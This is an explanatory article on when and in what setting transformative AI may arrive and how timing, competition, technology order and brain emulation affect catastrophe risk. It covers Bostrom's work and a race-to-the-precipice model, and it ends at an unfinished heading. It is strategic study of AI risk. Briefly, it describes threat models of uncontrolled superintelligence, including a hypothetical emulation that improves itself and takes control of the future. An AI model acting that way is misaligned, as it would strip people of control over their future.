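# When and in what world transformative AI will arrive, and how that changes its expected value

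## What the setting consists of and how it enters an estimate of value

Transformative artificial intelligence (AI) is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. Researchers, companies and governments try to forecast when it will arrive, and public discussion of their forecasts is mostly about the year. A forecast of the year also involves assumptions about how much computing power will exist then, how many developers will be close to the same result, and which other powerful technologies people will already be using. The setting of transformative AI is the date together with these circumstances.

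The setting matters because the same AI could turn out well in one world and badly in another. A developer with no close rival, working after decades of safety research, can take precautions that a hurried developer would skip. Estimating how good or bad the arrival will be therefore requires a forecast of the setting and some view of how things would turn out in each possible setting.

### Transformative AI, human-level AI and superintelligence

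The usual definition of transformative AI comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, counted AI as transformative if it sets off a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this leaves a great deal to judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed version that AI can meet in any of three ways. AI could be able to do all the work of human scientists in developing some other technology that drives the change. It could perform, at roughly the cost of hiring people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages. Or the technology that drives the change could itself be a use of AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons.

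Readers tend to picture too small a change when they think of transformative AI. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than the effect of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. People who call AI a "4th industrial revolution" usually have a far smaller change in mind.

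Human-level AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), is defined by its abilities. Google DeepMind's definition, which *Pathways to AGI* (2026) quotes, requires AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, a usage that comes mostly from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Transformative AI is instead defined by its effect on society. An AI that could read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments might speed up technology enormously while remaining poor at many other things people do. Karnofsky wanted the term to include such systems, partly because their risks and benefits could differ from those of superintelligence.

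Conversely, AI could match people at most tasks and still change little for a while, because it costs too much to run or because firms are slow to reorganize around it. The research group Convergence Analysis therefore separates the date developers build transformative AI from the date it transforms society. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the policy research organization RAND, uses three stages: capability, deployment and societal transformation.

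Whether AI counts as transformative depends on how large and how lasting a change it brings. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) compared four earlier definitions and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. They put practically irreversible change at the core of the idea, meaning change that no group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. Electricity meets that condition, since removing it now would probably kill a great many people. So do nuclear weapons, although they changed war and diplomacy far more than the rest of life. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone therefore proposed several levels of transformation, placing change on the scale of the industrial revolution well above lasting change in one important domain.

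Writers have since used the term in different ways. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) applies it only to machines that perform every economically valuable task better than humans. Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, would apply it to AI that can pass for a human worker in half of all jobs, weighted by pay. In *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek describe a starting assumption for a 2025 conference of economists. It is closer to superintelligence, with millions of systems at or above the level of the brightest people, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a human.

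These differences can move a forecast by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of labor was 2116. The two milestones sound nearly alike, so the 69-year gap probably reflects their wording more than any considered view about the technology. This is a good reason to check what a forecaster means before comparing dates.

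### The four parts of the setting

The arrival date determines how long people have to prepare. Convergence Analysis notes that if transformative AI is a century away, researchers have a long time to work on making it safe, whereas if it is two years away, immediate and drastic action might be needed worldwide. Extra time helps only if someone uses it well, and other dangers continue in the meantime.

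Computing power affects how well developers need to understand what they are building. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book, gives the argument that hardware and insight can substitute for each other, so a developer with enough hardware can reach powerful AI by brute force. Such a developer may have a poorer idea of how the system will behave. Plentiful hardware could also make the arrival of powerful AI more sudden if there is a hardware overhang, meaning existing computing power that could be used at once to run or train much stronger AI.

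Competition among developers limits how much time they can spend on safety. A team three years ahead of everyone else can test for a year and still finish first, but a team with a three-month lead would fall behind. Researchers use formal models of races to work out how much safety that team would give up. Less competition might therefore lower the risk of an accident, but it might also leave most people with a smaller share of the benefits. In the volume that Agrawal and colleagues introduce, Athey and Morton analyze countries that import AI from a provider with monopoly power. Workers there can lose their jobs and also some of their purchasing power, because the provider keeps much of the gain.

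Other technologies change what the world gains or loses by waiting for superintelligence. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) supposes that people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years, without any help from superintelligence. Fifty more years of safety research would then expose people alive today to about as much risk of death as a wait of less than ten years does now. Waiting would instead become more dangerous if cheap new bioweapons spread before superintelligence arrived, because people would lack the protection that a well-behaved superintelligence might offer.

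### The expected value and the two kinds of risk

Let *s* stand for one complete setting: a date, an amount of computing power, a field of developers and a stock of other technologies. Let *P(s)* be the probability of that setting, and *V* the value of how things turn out. Then

E[V] = Σₛ P(s) × E[V | s]

The expected value is the sum, over all settings, of each setting's probability times the expected value given that setting. The settings must not overlap and must cover every possibility, including a world in which transformative AI never comes. The expected value given a setting is also an average, because even a person who knew the setting exactly would not know the outcome.

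Much of that second factor depends on two risks. Transition risk is the one-off chance that the arrival of superintelligence ends in catastrophe, which Bostrom called "step risk" in 2014. Background hazard, his "state risk", is the yearly chance of death or catastrophe from everything else while the world waits. Background hazard accumulates over time. As EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains, an asteroid strike is more likely by 2030 than by 2029 because the exposure is longer. Transition risk comes from the change itself, and there is no general presumption that a later or slower change is safer. In economics, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) also separate state risk from transition risk in *Existential Risk and Growth*, and they count as an existential catastrophe anything that kills everyone or permanently reduces global welfare to about zero.

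A wait adds to the first risk and may reduce the second. If the background hazard is *h* per year, the wait is *T* years and the transition risk at the end of it is *p*, the chance of coming through both is

(1 − h)ᵀ × (1 − p)

The person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who already exist. The impersonal view also counts everyone who might live in the future, so it depends mostly on whether humanity survives. Suppose, for illustration, that fifty years of safety research would cut the transition risk from 20% to 10%. The forum post *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* uses 0.1% a year as an example of the background risk of extinction. At that rate, humanity has about a 5% chance of going extinct during the fifty years, so its overall chance of survival is about 86% with the delay, compared with 80% with an immediate launch.

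The calculation is very different for an individual. Bostrom takes the average remaining life expectancy of people alive today as 40 years, which corresponds to a constant 2.5% yearly risk of death. Only about 28% of them would survive a fifty-year wait, and about 25% would survive both the wait and the transition. The delay is good for humanity on the impersonal view, but most people alive today would die before seeing the result. These figures are not a complete evaluation, because they leave out how good life would be before and after the transition, but they show why two people who agree on every risk can disagree about timing.

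The size of the background hazard is disputed. In his 2014 book, Bostrom treated it as low compared with the risk from AI. *Superintelligence 27* records an objection from Kenzi Amodei based on the absence of visible alien civilizations. Something appears to stop civilizations from spreading through space. It is probably not runaway AI, because an AI that took over its home planet and expanded would be as visible as an expanding civilization. If the obstacle lies in humanity's future, some other danger is likely to arrive before superintelligence does. The argument is a weak guide to policy, because the obstacle may equally lie in the past, for instance at the origin of life, and no known danger looks deadly enough to stop nearly every civilization.

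### Learning the date and changing the date

The formula is easy to misuse. Take an example in which all the numbers are invented. Transformative AI arrives early with probability 0.6, and an early arrival carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. It arrives late with probability 0.4, and a late arrival carries a 30% risk. The overall risk is

0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 30% = 12% + 12% = 24%

If a good outcome is worth 1 and a catastrophe 0, the expected value is 0.76.

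Now suppose we learn from a reliable source that AI will be late. The early worlds drop out of the sum, and the estimate of the risk rises from 24% to 30%. A government that forces AI to be late would not necessarily raise the risk to 30%. The late worlds in the example may be dangerous because of whatever made them late. Perhaps AI proved hard to control and developers kept failing to fix it, or a war cut off the supply of chips and left hostile states racing each other. A world where AI would have arrived early, but a government deliberately delays it, has neither problem.

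The effect of a forced delay on the risk depends on what happens during the delay. If safety research cuts the risk in the formerly early worlds from 20% to 15%, the overall risk falls to 21%, even though AI now arrives late in every world. If rivals catch up and spare hardware accumulates, raising the risk in those worlds to 35%, the overall risk becomes 33%. The 30% in the original forecast isn't enough to determine either result. Statisticians write P(catastrophe | late) for the risk after learning that AI is late, and P(catastrophe | do(late)) for the risk after making it late.

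One of the models in Bostrom's 2026 paper shows how much these can differ. A decision-maker has a system that is ready to launch, but does not know whether its risk of causing catastrophe is 1%, 99% or one of five values in between. Safety work steadily lowers the risk, and the decision-maker occasionally runs a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The best policy is to launch soon if the tests go well and to keep working if they do not. Launches therefore come early in worlds where the system was fairly safe from the start, and late in worlds where it was dangerous. Someone who saw only the launch dates would find that later launches were associated with more dangerous worlds, even though waiting made the system safer in every world.

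This is also why a probability alone is of limited use to a government. Sarma and colleagues observe that a decision-maker who knows an event has a 20% chance still knows little about whether a particular action would change that chance. They want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how the expected date would move under a different investment or diplomatic policy. Even a good answer about the date would be incomplete, because a policy that changes the date can also change the rest of the setting. In one of Bostrom's examples, a pause with an exemption for national security could move AI work from civilian companies to the military.

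The four parts of the setting also change together without anyone intervening. According to *Superintelligence 27*, faster hardware progress brings AI sooner, makes a hardware overhang more likely and gives small projects a better chance against large ones. Bostrom adds that major medical breakthroughs are more plausible before AGI if AGI is several decades away.

For this reason a forecaster cannot estimate the parts separately and multiply the probabilities. Suppose the 30% risk in the late worlds of the example is an average of 40% where spare hardware is plentiful and 20% where it is not, while the risk in early worlds is 20% either way. A forecaster gives late arrival a probability of 0.4 and plentiful hardware a probability of 0.5. Multiplying them assumes that half of the late worlds have plentiful hardware, so the overall risk is 24%, as before. But hardware accumulates over time.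 If nine in ten late worlds have plenty of it, and only about a quarter of early ones do, the risk in the late worlds is 38% and the overall risk is about 27%. The forecaster's estimate is then three points too low, even though both separate probabilities were correct.

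## Which powerful technology should arrive first, 2002 to 2014

Some of the earliest writing on when transformative AI should arrive was about whether superintelligence should come before or after molecular nanotechnology, the proposed ability to build machines atom by atom. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) listed ways humanity might suddenly go extinct, in rough order of probability. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, ahead of nuclear war, and badly programmed superintelligence came fourth.

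The main fear was of self-replicating robots the size of bacteria, which could feed on dirt and destroy the biosphere. Building them would require no rare isotopes or large factories, so governments would struggle to control who had them. A defense would need something like a worldwide immune system of protective nanomachines, which seemed much harder to build than the robots. Bostrom therefore expected a period of vulnerability between the first dangerous robots and the first adequate defenses.

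### Differential technological development

A ban would probably not close that gap. Bostrom thought no one could reliably stop a technology with large commercial potential, at least in a world of many independent states with limited surveillance. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, since a few violations do little damage, but a single violation of a ban on robots that copy themselves in the wild could be fatal.

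Governments and funders have some influence over how fast each technology develops, and so over which arrives first. Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. In biology, that would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. His example of the danger was a mousepox virus that researchers in Australia created by accident while trying to make a contraceptive for mice. It killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones, and the researchers soon published the work.

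The principle is harder to apply when a technology helps both attackers and defenders. In 2002 Bostrom saw a strong initial case for pursuing surveillance technology vigorously, because it would make regulation easier to enforce. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* described surveillance as double-edged, since it could also help a totalitarian government stay in power permanently.

Scientists often object that steering technology is futile, because someone else will do whatever research one country gives up. Bostrom noticed that they rarely raise this objection when a government proposes to increase their funding. He also argued that policy could affect when a technology appears, who has it first and what defenses exist by then, even if the "technological completion conjecture" in *Superintelligence* is true. The conjecture is that people will eventually obtain every important capability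 that technology can provide, unless research effectively stops.

### Superintelligence before nanotechnology

A year after the paper on existential risks, Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* briefly argued that it would be better to develop superintelligence before nanotechnology. If superintelligence is possible, humanity will probably have to take the gamble of building it at some point. A superintelligence that turned out well could then protect people from the misuse of nanotechnology in war or terrorism, but nanotechnology would not protect them from a badly designed superintelligence. If nanotechnology came first, humanity would therefore have to survive the full danger of both.

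Bostrom concluded that building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible" would minimize the overall risk, but those two aims conflict if taking care requires time.

Bostrom argued in 2002 that a superintelligence could help protect people from nanotechnology even though it would develop nanotechnology very quickly. It would speed up the whole field, including the defenses, and so shorten the period of vulnerability. *Nanotech and AI*, a post from the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, makes a similar case with an analogy. Children lost in a forest full of wolves and bears might or might not be better off with guns, but a well-built AI would be like giving them an adult.

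Yudkowsky (2008), an early writer on AI risk, reached the same order, AI before nanotechnology, in a chapter for the volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The chapter compares technologies by their effects on each other and largely sets aside how dangerous each one is alone. A successful "Friendly AI", one whose goals are good for humanity, should help considerably with nanotechnology. Nanotechnology would not make Friendly AI easier and could make matters worse, because huge nanocomputers would let people build AI with less understanding without helping them make it safe.

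Yudkowsky was also more pessimistic than many nanotechnologists about developing defenses before weapons. Guns appeared centuries before bulletproof vests, armies used smallpox as a weapon before there was a vaccine, and there is still no shield against a nuclear explosion. He was also cautious about how much anyone can change the order in which technologies arrive. A small group can speed up a technology it likes, but slowing one down takes broad political support, and stopping one completely tends to require everyone to agree.

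### How much the wait has to achieve

An example with invented numbers shows what the argument depends on. Suppose that nanotechnology carries a 10% risk of existential catastrophe and that a successful superintelligence would remove nine tenths of it. Suppose also that the transition risk of an early superintelligence is 30%. If superintelligence comes first, humanity has a 70% chance of surviving its arrival and then faces only a 1% risk from nanotechnology:

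0.7 × 0.99 = 69.3%

If nanotechnology comes first and the transition risk stays at 30%, the chance of surviving both is

0.9 × 0.7 = 63%

The better order raises the chance of survival by about six percentage points. But if nanotechnology comes first, superintelligence arrives later, and people may use the extra time to make it safer. If the transition risk after the wait is *a*, the chance of survival is 0.9 × (1 − *a*). This is higher than 69.3% only if *a* is below 23%, so the wait would have to remove almost a quarter of the original transition risk.

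The threshold depends heavily on how dangerous nanotechnology is. Safety work during the wait would only have to lower the transition risk to 28.7% if the nanotechnology risk were 2%, but to 3% if it were 30%, which would be hard for any research program to achieve. Yudkowsky's point about nanocomputers makes waiting less attractive. If nanocomputers added five percentage points to the transition risk, safety work would have to cut that risk by twelve percentage points instead of seven.

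The example also assumes that a successful superintelligence would remove most of the later danger. In his 2014 book, Bostrom expects it to prevent many accidents because it would make fewer mistakes than people. Preventing wars and arms races is harder, but he expects it to do this too, at least if it forms a "singleton", a single top-level decision-maker with no effective rival. If a superintelligence removed none of the nanotechnology risk, developing it first would give the same 63% as developing it second, and any safety gained by waiting would make second the better choice.

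Delaying both technologies and still building superintelligence first would be better, if anyone could manage it. With the transition risk down to 23%, the chance of survival would be 0.77 × 0.99, or about 76%. Twenty years of background hazard at 0.1% a year would reduce this only to about 75%. Bostrom makes the same distinction between order and date in his book. On the impersonal view, if natural hazards and other dangers unrelated to new technology are small, it may not matter much whether superintelligence comes soon or late, provided it comes before the other dangerous technologies.

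By 2014 Bostrom had come to think that waiting would probably help a good deal, a substantial change from "as soon as possible". *Superintelligence* gives several reasons to expect the transition risk to fall significantly over a few decades, though it gives no figure for the fall. Researchers had only recently recognized the control problem, the problem of making sure that a superintelligence does what its makers intend, and had found most of their best ideas about it within the previous decade or so. More time might also bring better international cooperation and a public more used to thinking about global risks. Bostrom rated the background hazard as low, so waiting seemed to add little danger.

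People might also fail to use a delay to prepare. Bostrom reconstructs an argument for this from Eric Drexler's writing about nanotechnology. In this argument, society will prepare seriously for a technology only when it takes the technology seriously, which will happen only when a large research effort is under way. An effort that starts early also takes longer to succeed, because the supporting technologies are less advanced. Starting a dangerous project early could therefore give people more years to prepare than holding back would.

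Bostrom does not endorse this argument and has moral doubts about strategies that work by exploiting other people's irrationality. The argument also works only if an early start adds more time for preparation than it takes away by bringing the technology closer. But it does reveal a weakness in the simple calculation, in which the transition risk falls just because time passes.

### Making people more intelligent first

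Another way to improve preparation is to improve the people doing it. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (The Conversation, 2014), Bostrom suggested that the most attractive path to superintelligence might be indirect, with people first enhancing their own intelligence, for instance by genetic engineering, and building better institutions.

But more intelligent people would probably also build AI sooner. Bostrom's 2014 book starts with an extreme case, a "universal accelerator" that speeds up literally everything. This would change nothing that matters, because the same events would happen in the same order, only faster. If higher intelligence speeds up AI research and safety research equally, people will have fewer years to prepare for superintelligence but will have made just as much intellectual progress by the time it arrives.

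Bostrom expects the effect to favor safety, for two reasons. Work on the control problem allows little trial and error, so it may depend more on exceptional ability than AI development does. More intelligent people are also more likely to see in advance that the problem is important. The first reason now looks weaker than it did in 2014, because much current safety research consists of experiments on working AI systems.

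Faster thinking would not help much with some other dangers. Bostrom imagines a new weapon that would give every later war a one-in-ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The best preparation might be several more generations of countries learning to live in peace. If greater intelligence brought the weapon sooner without making countries learn faster, it would make the world less safe.

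Yudkowsky agreed that real success in enhancing human intelligence would make Friendly AI easier, but doubted that it would come in time. Biological research is slow, regulators might refuse to approve experiments on people, and even geniuses need years to learn a field. To provide a kind of ability that humanity does not already have, enhancement would also need to raise a Nobel laureate beyond anything human, not just raise an average person to an IQ of 140. A person changed that much might go insane, since the brain did not evolve to be modified.

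### The case for brain emulation

Whole brain emulation would involve scanning a human brain in fine detail and running the result on a computer as a working mind. In 2002, Bostrom called it the main possible exception to the rule that superintelligence should arrive before nanotechnology. Nanotechnology would make the scanning much easier, so if the safest kind of superintelligence is an improved emulation, that is a reason to want nanotechnology first.

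Bostrom's 2014 book examines whether emulation would be safer than AI that people design from scratch. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, summarized his answer in *Superintelligence 27*. He has doubts about all three supposed benefits of emulation.

People have long experience of how human minds behave, so they might find an emulation easier to predict than an unfamiliar AI. But that experience is of ordinary brains, so it would be a poorer guide once someone began to modify an emulation to make it more intelligent, which is when the danger becomes serious. Engineers could also design an AI so that people could understand it, which no one did with the brain.

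An emulation might inherit human values, so no one would have to write them into a program. But preserving a person's values may take a more accurate copy than preserving the ability to do useful work, so companies might start using emulations that can do a job but whose characters have changed. In the article for The Conversation, Bostrom thought an early, crude version of the technology would probably produce a distorted, only partly human mind. Even accurate copying would not guarantee good results, because people are often not very nice. In one of the disasters in Bostrom's 2002 paper, a single emulation improves itself until it is far more powerful than everyone else, then stops other people from becoming emulations and shapes the future to suit its own wishes.

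Bostrom's book describes safeguards that would suit emulations particularly well. Their makers could adjust their moods and motives with the digital equivalent of drugs. They could also try each improvement on a few emulations and have a panel of unmodified ones study the effects before allowing wider use. But such experiments would raise ethical objections because the emulations might be conscious. Restrictions on the research could slow careful groups and let less scrupulous ones take the lead.

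The last supposed benefit is a slower takeoff, which would give people more time to react. Emulations might improve mainly by running faster and in greater numbers, without thinking in a fundamentally better way. They might also be so inefficient that they would arrive with little hardware overhang. Bostrom was not convinced that the takeoff would be slower, and Grace suggested that progress in emulation might be unusually abrupt. Bostrom also saw a disadvantage in a slow takeoff, which would make a multipolar outcome more likely, with several competing powers and no singleton.

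### Technology coupling

Even if emulation is the safest path, it doesn't follow that governments should fund emulation research, because that research may produce something else. Bostrom uses the term "technology coupling" for cases where the timing of two technologies is linked, so that developing one tends to lead to the other. The second may be a necessary step toward the first or an obvious next use of it.

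Scientists who try to emulate a brain will collect large amounts of data about its structure and build better models of how its circuits work. Other researchers could use these results to make neuromorphic AI, which imitates some features of the brain without copying any particular person. Bostrom thought this might be worse than synthetic AI, which is designed without imitating the brain. A project that pursues brain emulation because it seems safest might therefore lead to neuromorphic AI, the most dangerous outcome.

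Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 15% if emulation comes first, 30% if synthetic AI does and 45% if neuromorphic AI does. Suppose also that synthetic AI comes first without any special effort, while a large emulation program leads to emulation with probability *q* and to neuromorphic AI otherwise. The program then lowers the risk only if *q* is above 0.5, even though emulation carries half the risk of synthetic AI.

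The book calls the strength of this coupling debatable. Emulation would require accurate models of small parts of the brain, such as each type of neuron, and a way to scan how the parts connect, but not an understanding of how thinking works. But AI research has often borrowed from the study of brains and behavior. Artificial neural networks began as simplified models of neurons, and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, took inspiration from behaviorist psychology. That year, Bostrom wrote in The Conversation that work on emulation would probably spill over into neuromorphic AI before it achieved even a crude emulation.

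Yudkowsky had gone further in 2008, arguing that it was implausible that someone would emulate a person and safely improve the emulation before anyone anywhere built AI. He compared the plan to making a jumbo jet by enlarging a living bird. By the time anyone could scan and run a whole brain, he argued, researchers would have had detailed pictures of working neural circuits for years, and far more computing power than they needed for AI. Improving the emulated mind would require a still deeper understanding of the brain.

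So far Yudkowsky has been right about the order. Companies have built very capable AI from artificial neural networks, while an emulation of a human brain may still be decades away.

### The second transition

Even if emulation succeeded, the world would probably face a second transition when someone built AI, which Bostrom expected to be the more powerful technology ultimately. A path that begins with emulation therefore has two transition risks.

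There are some reasons to expect the second transition to be safer than a direct move to AI. Fast and numerous emulations would already exist, so the arrival of AI should be less abrupt. The emulations would also be closer to the AI in ability than ordinary people are, which should make the AI easier to control. If they were more intelligent than people, they would bring some of the advantages of cognitive enhancement to safety work. The group that led in emulation might also have a longer lead over its rivals, which would let it develop AI with less pressure to hurry.

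Return to the example, in which emulation has a 15% risk and going directly to synthetic AI has a 30% risk. If the second transition carries a 10% risk, the total for the emulation path is

1 − (0.85 × 0.90) = 23.5%

Emulation is still the safer path, but the large emulation program now needs about a 70% chance of producing a real emulation, instead of 50%. If the risk of the second transition is about 18% or more, emulation has no advantage.

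Bostrom concluded that emulation would probably make the first transition safer, but that its effect on the total risk was unclear. According to *Superintelligence 27*, promoting emulation looks better to someone who holds the following views:

- People are unlikely to solve the control problem for AI by themselves.
- Neuromorphic AI, the second transition and multipolar outcomes are not especially worrying.
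- Emulation and AI would otherwise arrive at about the same time.
- Superintelligence should come neither very early nor very late.

The timing condition is needed because extra funding can change the order only if emulation and AI would otherwise arrive at about the same time. If emulation were certain to come first, speeding it up would only leave less time to prepare. If it were far behind, as it appears to be in 2026, even a large program would probably not put it ahead of AI.

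The person-affecting view makes speed more attractive. Grace pointed out that this effect is weaker once people have a reasonable chance of living much longer by other means.

Other writers have also disagreed or been undecided about whether to speed up emulation. In *Hurry Or Delay Ems?*, the economist Robin Hanson notes that some people want to delay emulations so that society can think about them first, while others want visible projects to begin sooner because they doubt society will think seriously about emulations until then. In *Whole brain emulation*, the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours supports research on how to govern the technology but is not sure that speeding it up would be good overall.

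## Who builds it and how a race changes the risk, 2009 to 2013

Arguments about the order in which technologies arrive mostly treat humanity as a single decision-maker. But several companies, governments or universities may try to build the same AI at once. The danger could then depend on which of them succeeds first and how close behind the others are.

### The AGI-09 survey

*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) was an early attempt to quantify this. It surveyed 21 participants at AGI-09, a March 2009 conference in Washington for researchers interested in human-level AI. Eleven were academics, including six PhD students, and most of the others did research for companies or independent organizations.

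The questions about danger concerned the first AI to pass the Turing test by conversing well enough to seem human. Participants estimated the probability of a bad outcome for humanity if an open-source project, the US military or a for-profit company built it. Their answers varied widely, and four put the probability above 60% for every developer. Only four gave the same figure for all three, so most thought it mattered who built the AI, but they disagreed about which developer would be the most dangerous.

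Part of the disagreement may come from the question, which combines two dangers in a single probability of a bad outcome. Some participants worried mainly about the AI, and others about people misusing it. A disciplined military project, for example, might be unlikely to lose control of its AI but quite likely to use it as a weapon.

AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives further figures from the full 2011 paper. The median dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of passing the Turing test were 2020, 2040 and 2075. When participants imagined that the field received $100 billion a year, their estimates moved by only a few years, although some of them saw $1 billion instead because of a typo.

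In *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), many participants thought that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people. Some expected massive funding to slow progress, because researchers would spend their time on administration and chasing money. Participants were especially doubtful about concentrating money on a few approaches. They were probably sincere, since they would have benefited from more funding themselves. But their doubt now looks mistaken, because much of the progress since then has required very expensive computing power.

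In *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011), Sandberg and Bostrom asked 35 people at another conference who was most likely to build human-level AI first. Respondents rated industry, academia and the military about equally likely, and more likely than open-source projects and small groups. Those who gave open-source projects a better chance also tended to give a higher probability to an extremely good outcome. Both surveys sampled few people, all of whom had chosen to attend a conference on the subject, so the results are weak evidence about the real probabilities. They also don't show how competition would affect how careful developers are.

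### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of that effect. It works as follows:

- There are *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to μ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins and builds the AI.
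- The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The number μ measures how much ability matters compared with taking risks. A team that drops all its precautions adds one point to its score. If capabilities range from 0 to 10, one point will rarely change the winner, but if they range from 0 to 0.5, a reckless team can beat a much more capable one.

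Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. They find it in three cases that differ in what the teams know.

**No information.** Suppose that no team knows any capability, even its own. The teams are then in identical positions, so they all choose the same safety *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. An extra win is worth *s* to the team instead of the (1 − *e*)*s* it would get from a rival's win, a gain of *es*. But the team also makes its AI more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs ε/*n*. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

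ε × es/μ = ε/n, so s = μ/(en)

Safety cannot exceed 1, so the risk of disaster is

1 − μ/(en) if μ < en, and 0 otherwise

**Private information.** Now suppose that each team knows only its own capability. More capable teams get higher scores in equilibrium, so a team with capability *c* wins if all the others have less, which has probability (c/μ)ⁿ⁻¹. A small cut in safety lets it overtake rivals slightly more capable than itself. The equilibrium condition is

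es(n − 1)cⁿ⁻² / ((1 − s′)μⁿ⁻¹) = (c/μ)ⁿ⁻¹

The left side is the gain from winning more often and the right side is the added danger in cases where the team would have won anyway. The term *s′* is the rate at which safety rises with capability. It appears because a more capable rival also takes more precautions, which makes it easier to overtake. The solution is a straight line:

s(c) = c / (en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1

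The winner is the most capable team, and the average capability of the best of *n* teams is nμ/(n + 1). The risk is therefore

1 − nμ / ((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if μ < en − e + 1

If μ is larger than that, the most capable teams take complete precautions, and the risk is

(en − e + 1)ⁿ / ((n + 1)μⁿ)

**Public information.** If every team knows every capability, only the gap Δ between the best two teams matters. Say the top team chooses safety *s*. To overtake it, the second team would have to reduce its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, so a win would be worth about *s* − Δ to it. Letting the top team win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The top team can therefore be as careful as it likes until these two values are equal:

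s − Δ = (1 − e)s, so s = Δ/e, again up to 1

The average gap is μ/(n + 1), which gives a risk of

1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) if μ < e

If μ is larger than *e*, some gaps are big enough for complete safety. The formula then needs a correction, because safety cannot rise above 1 however big the gap:

1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹ / (e(n + 1)μⁿ)

The table gives the risk of disaster when μ is 2, so that dropping all precautions is worth half the full range of capability.

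| Teams and enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Halving the enmity reduces the risk in every case where there was any risk. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging their projects. They are less hopeful about changing μ, which depends mostly on the technology, though funders could favor approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage.

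### Why information raises the risk

Two evenly matched teams that know nothing about either team's capability each expect to win half the time. Cutting safety would risk disaster in many races that a team could have won anyway, so neither team cuts it when μ is 2 and *e* is 1.

A team that knows it is weak has less to lose. With a capability of 0.2 out of 2, it beats its one rival only 10% of the time, so it takes a risk by choosing a safety level of 0.1. Usually a stronger and more careful team wins. The danger arises when both teams are weak, because the winner will then be a team that chose low safety.

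Public information creates a danger even when both teams are strong. Suppose their capabilities are 1.9 and 1.8. If each team knew only its own capability, the better team would choose a safety level of 0.95 and run a 5% risk. If both capabilities are public, the better team chooses a safety level of only 0.1, because anything higher would tempt its rival to overtake it, and the risk rises to 90%.

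The same knowledge can also make a race safer. If two teams have capabilities of 1 and 0, a leader that knows only its own capability will choose a safety level of 0.5, but a leader that also knows its rival's can take complete precautions. Which effect is larger depends on μ and the enmity. With two teams, μ at 1 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 56% with private information and 42% with public information. At high μ, public information is riskier, because two teams are more likely to have similar capabilities than to both have low ones.

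The no-information case is always the safest of the three, but also the strangest, since a team would normally know something about its own ability. Armstrong and colleagues thought it was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be or which method would work. It fits less well now that companies can compare their models on the same tests.

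### When more teams lower the risk

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. They never make it safer with no information or public information, but they can with private information when capability matters a great deal. For example, if μ is 10 and *e* is 1, the risk is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

In a race between two teams, only those with a capability below 2 take any risk. With five teams, this limit rises to 5, so each team is more likely to take risks. But a risk-taking team can win only if all the others are also below the limit. The chance that all teams are below it is 4% with two teams and about 3% with five. The best of five teams is also likely to be closer to the limit than the best of two, so the winner's average risk in these cases is one sixth instead of one third.

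This is a poor argument for encouraging more developers. When information is public, the same increase from two teams to five raises the risk from 10% to 22%. Armstrong and colleagues thought that dividing a project could help only in very specific situations, and only if the new teams did not remember each other's capabilities.

### How much a narrow lead is worth

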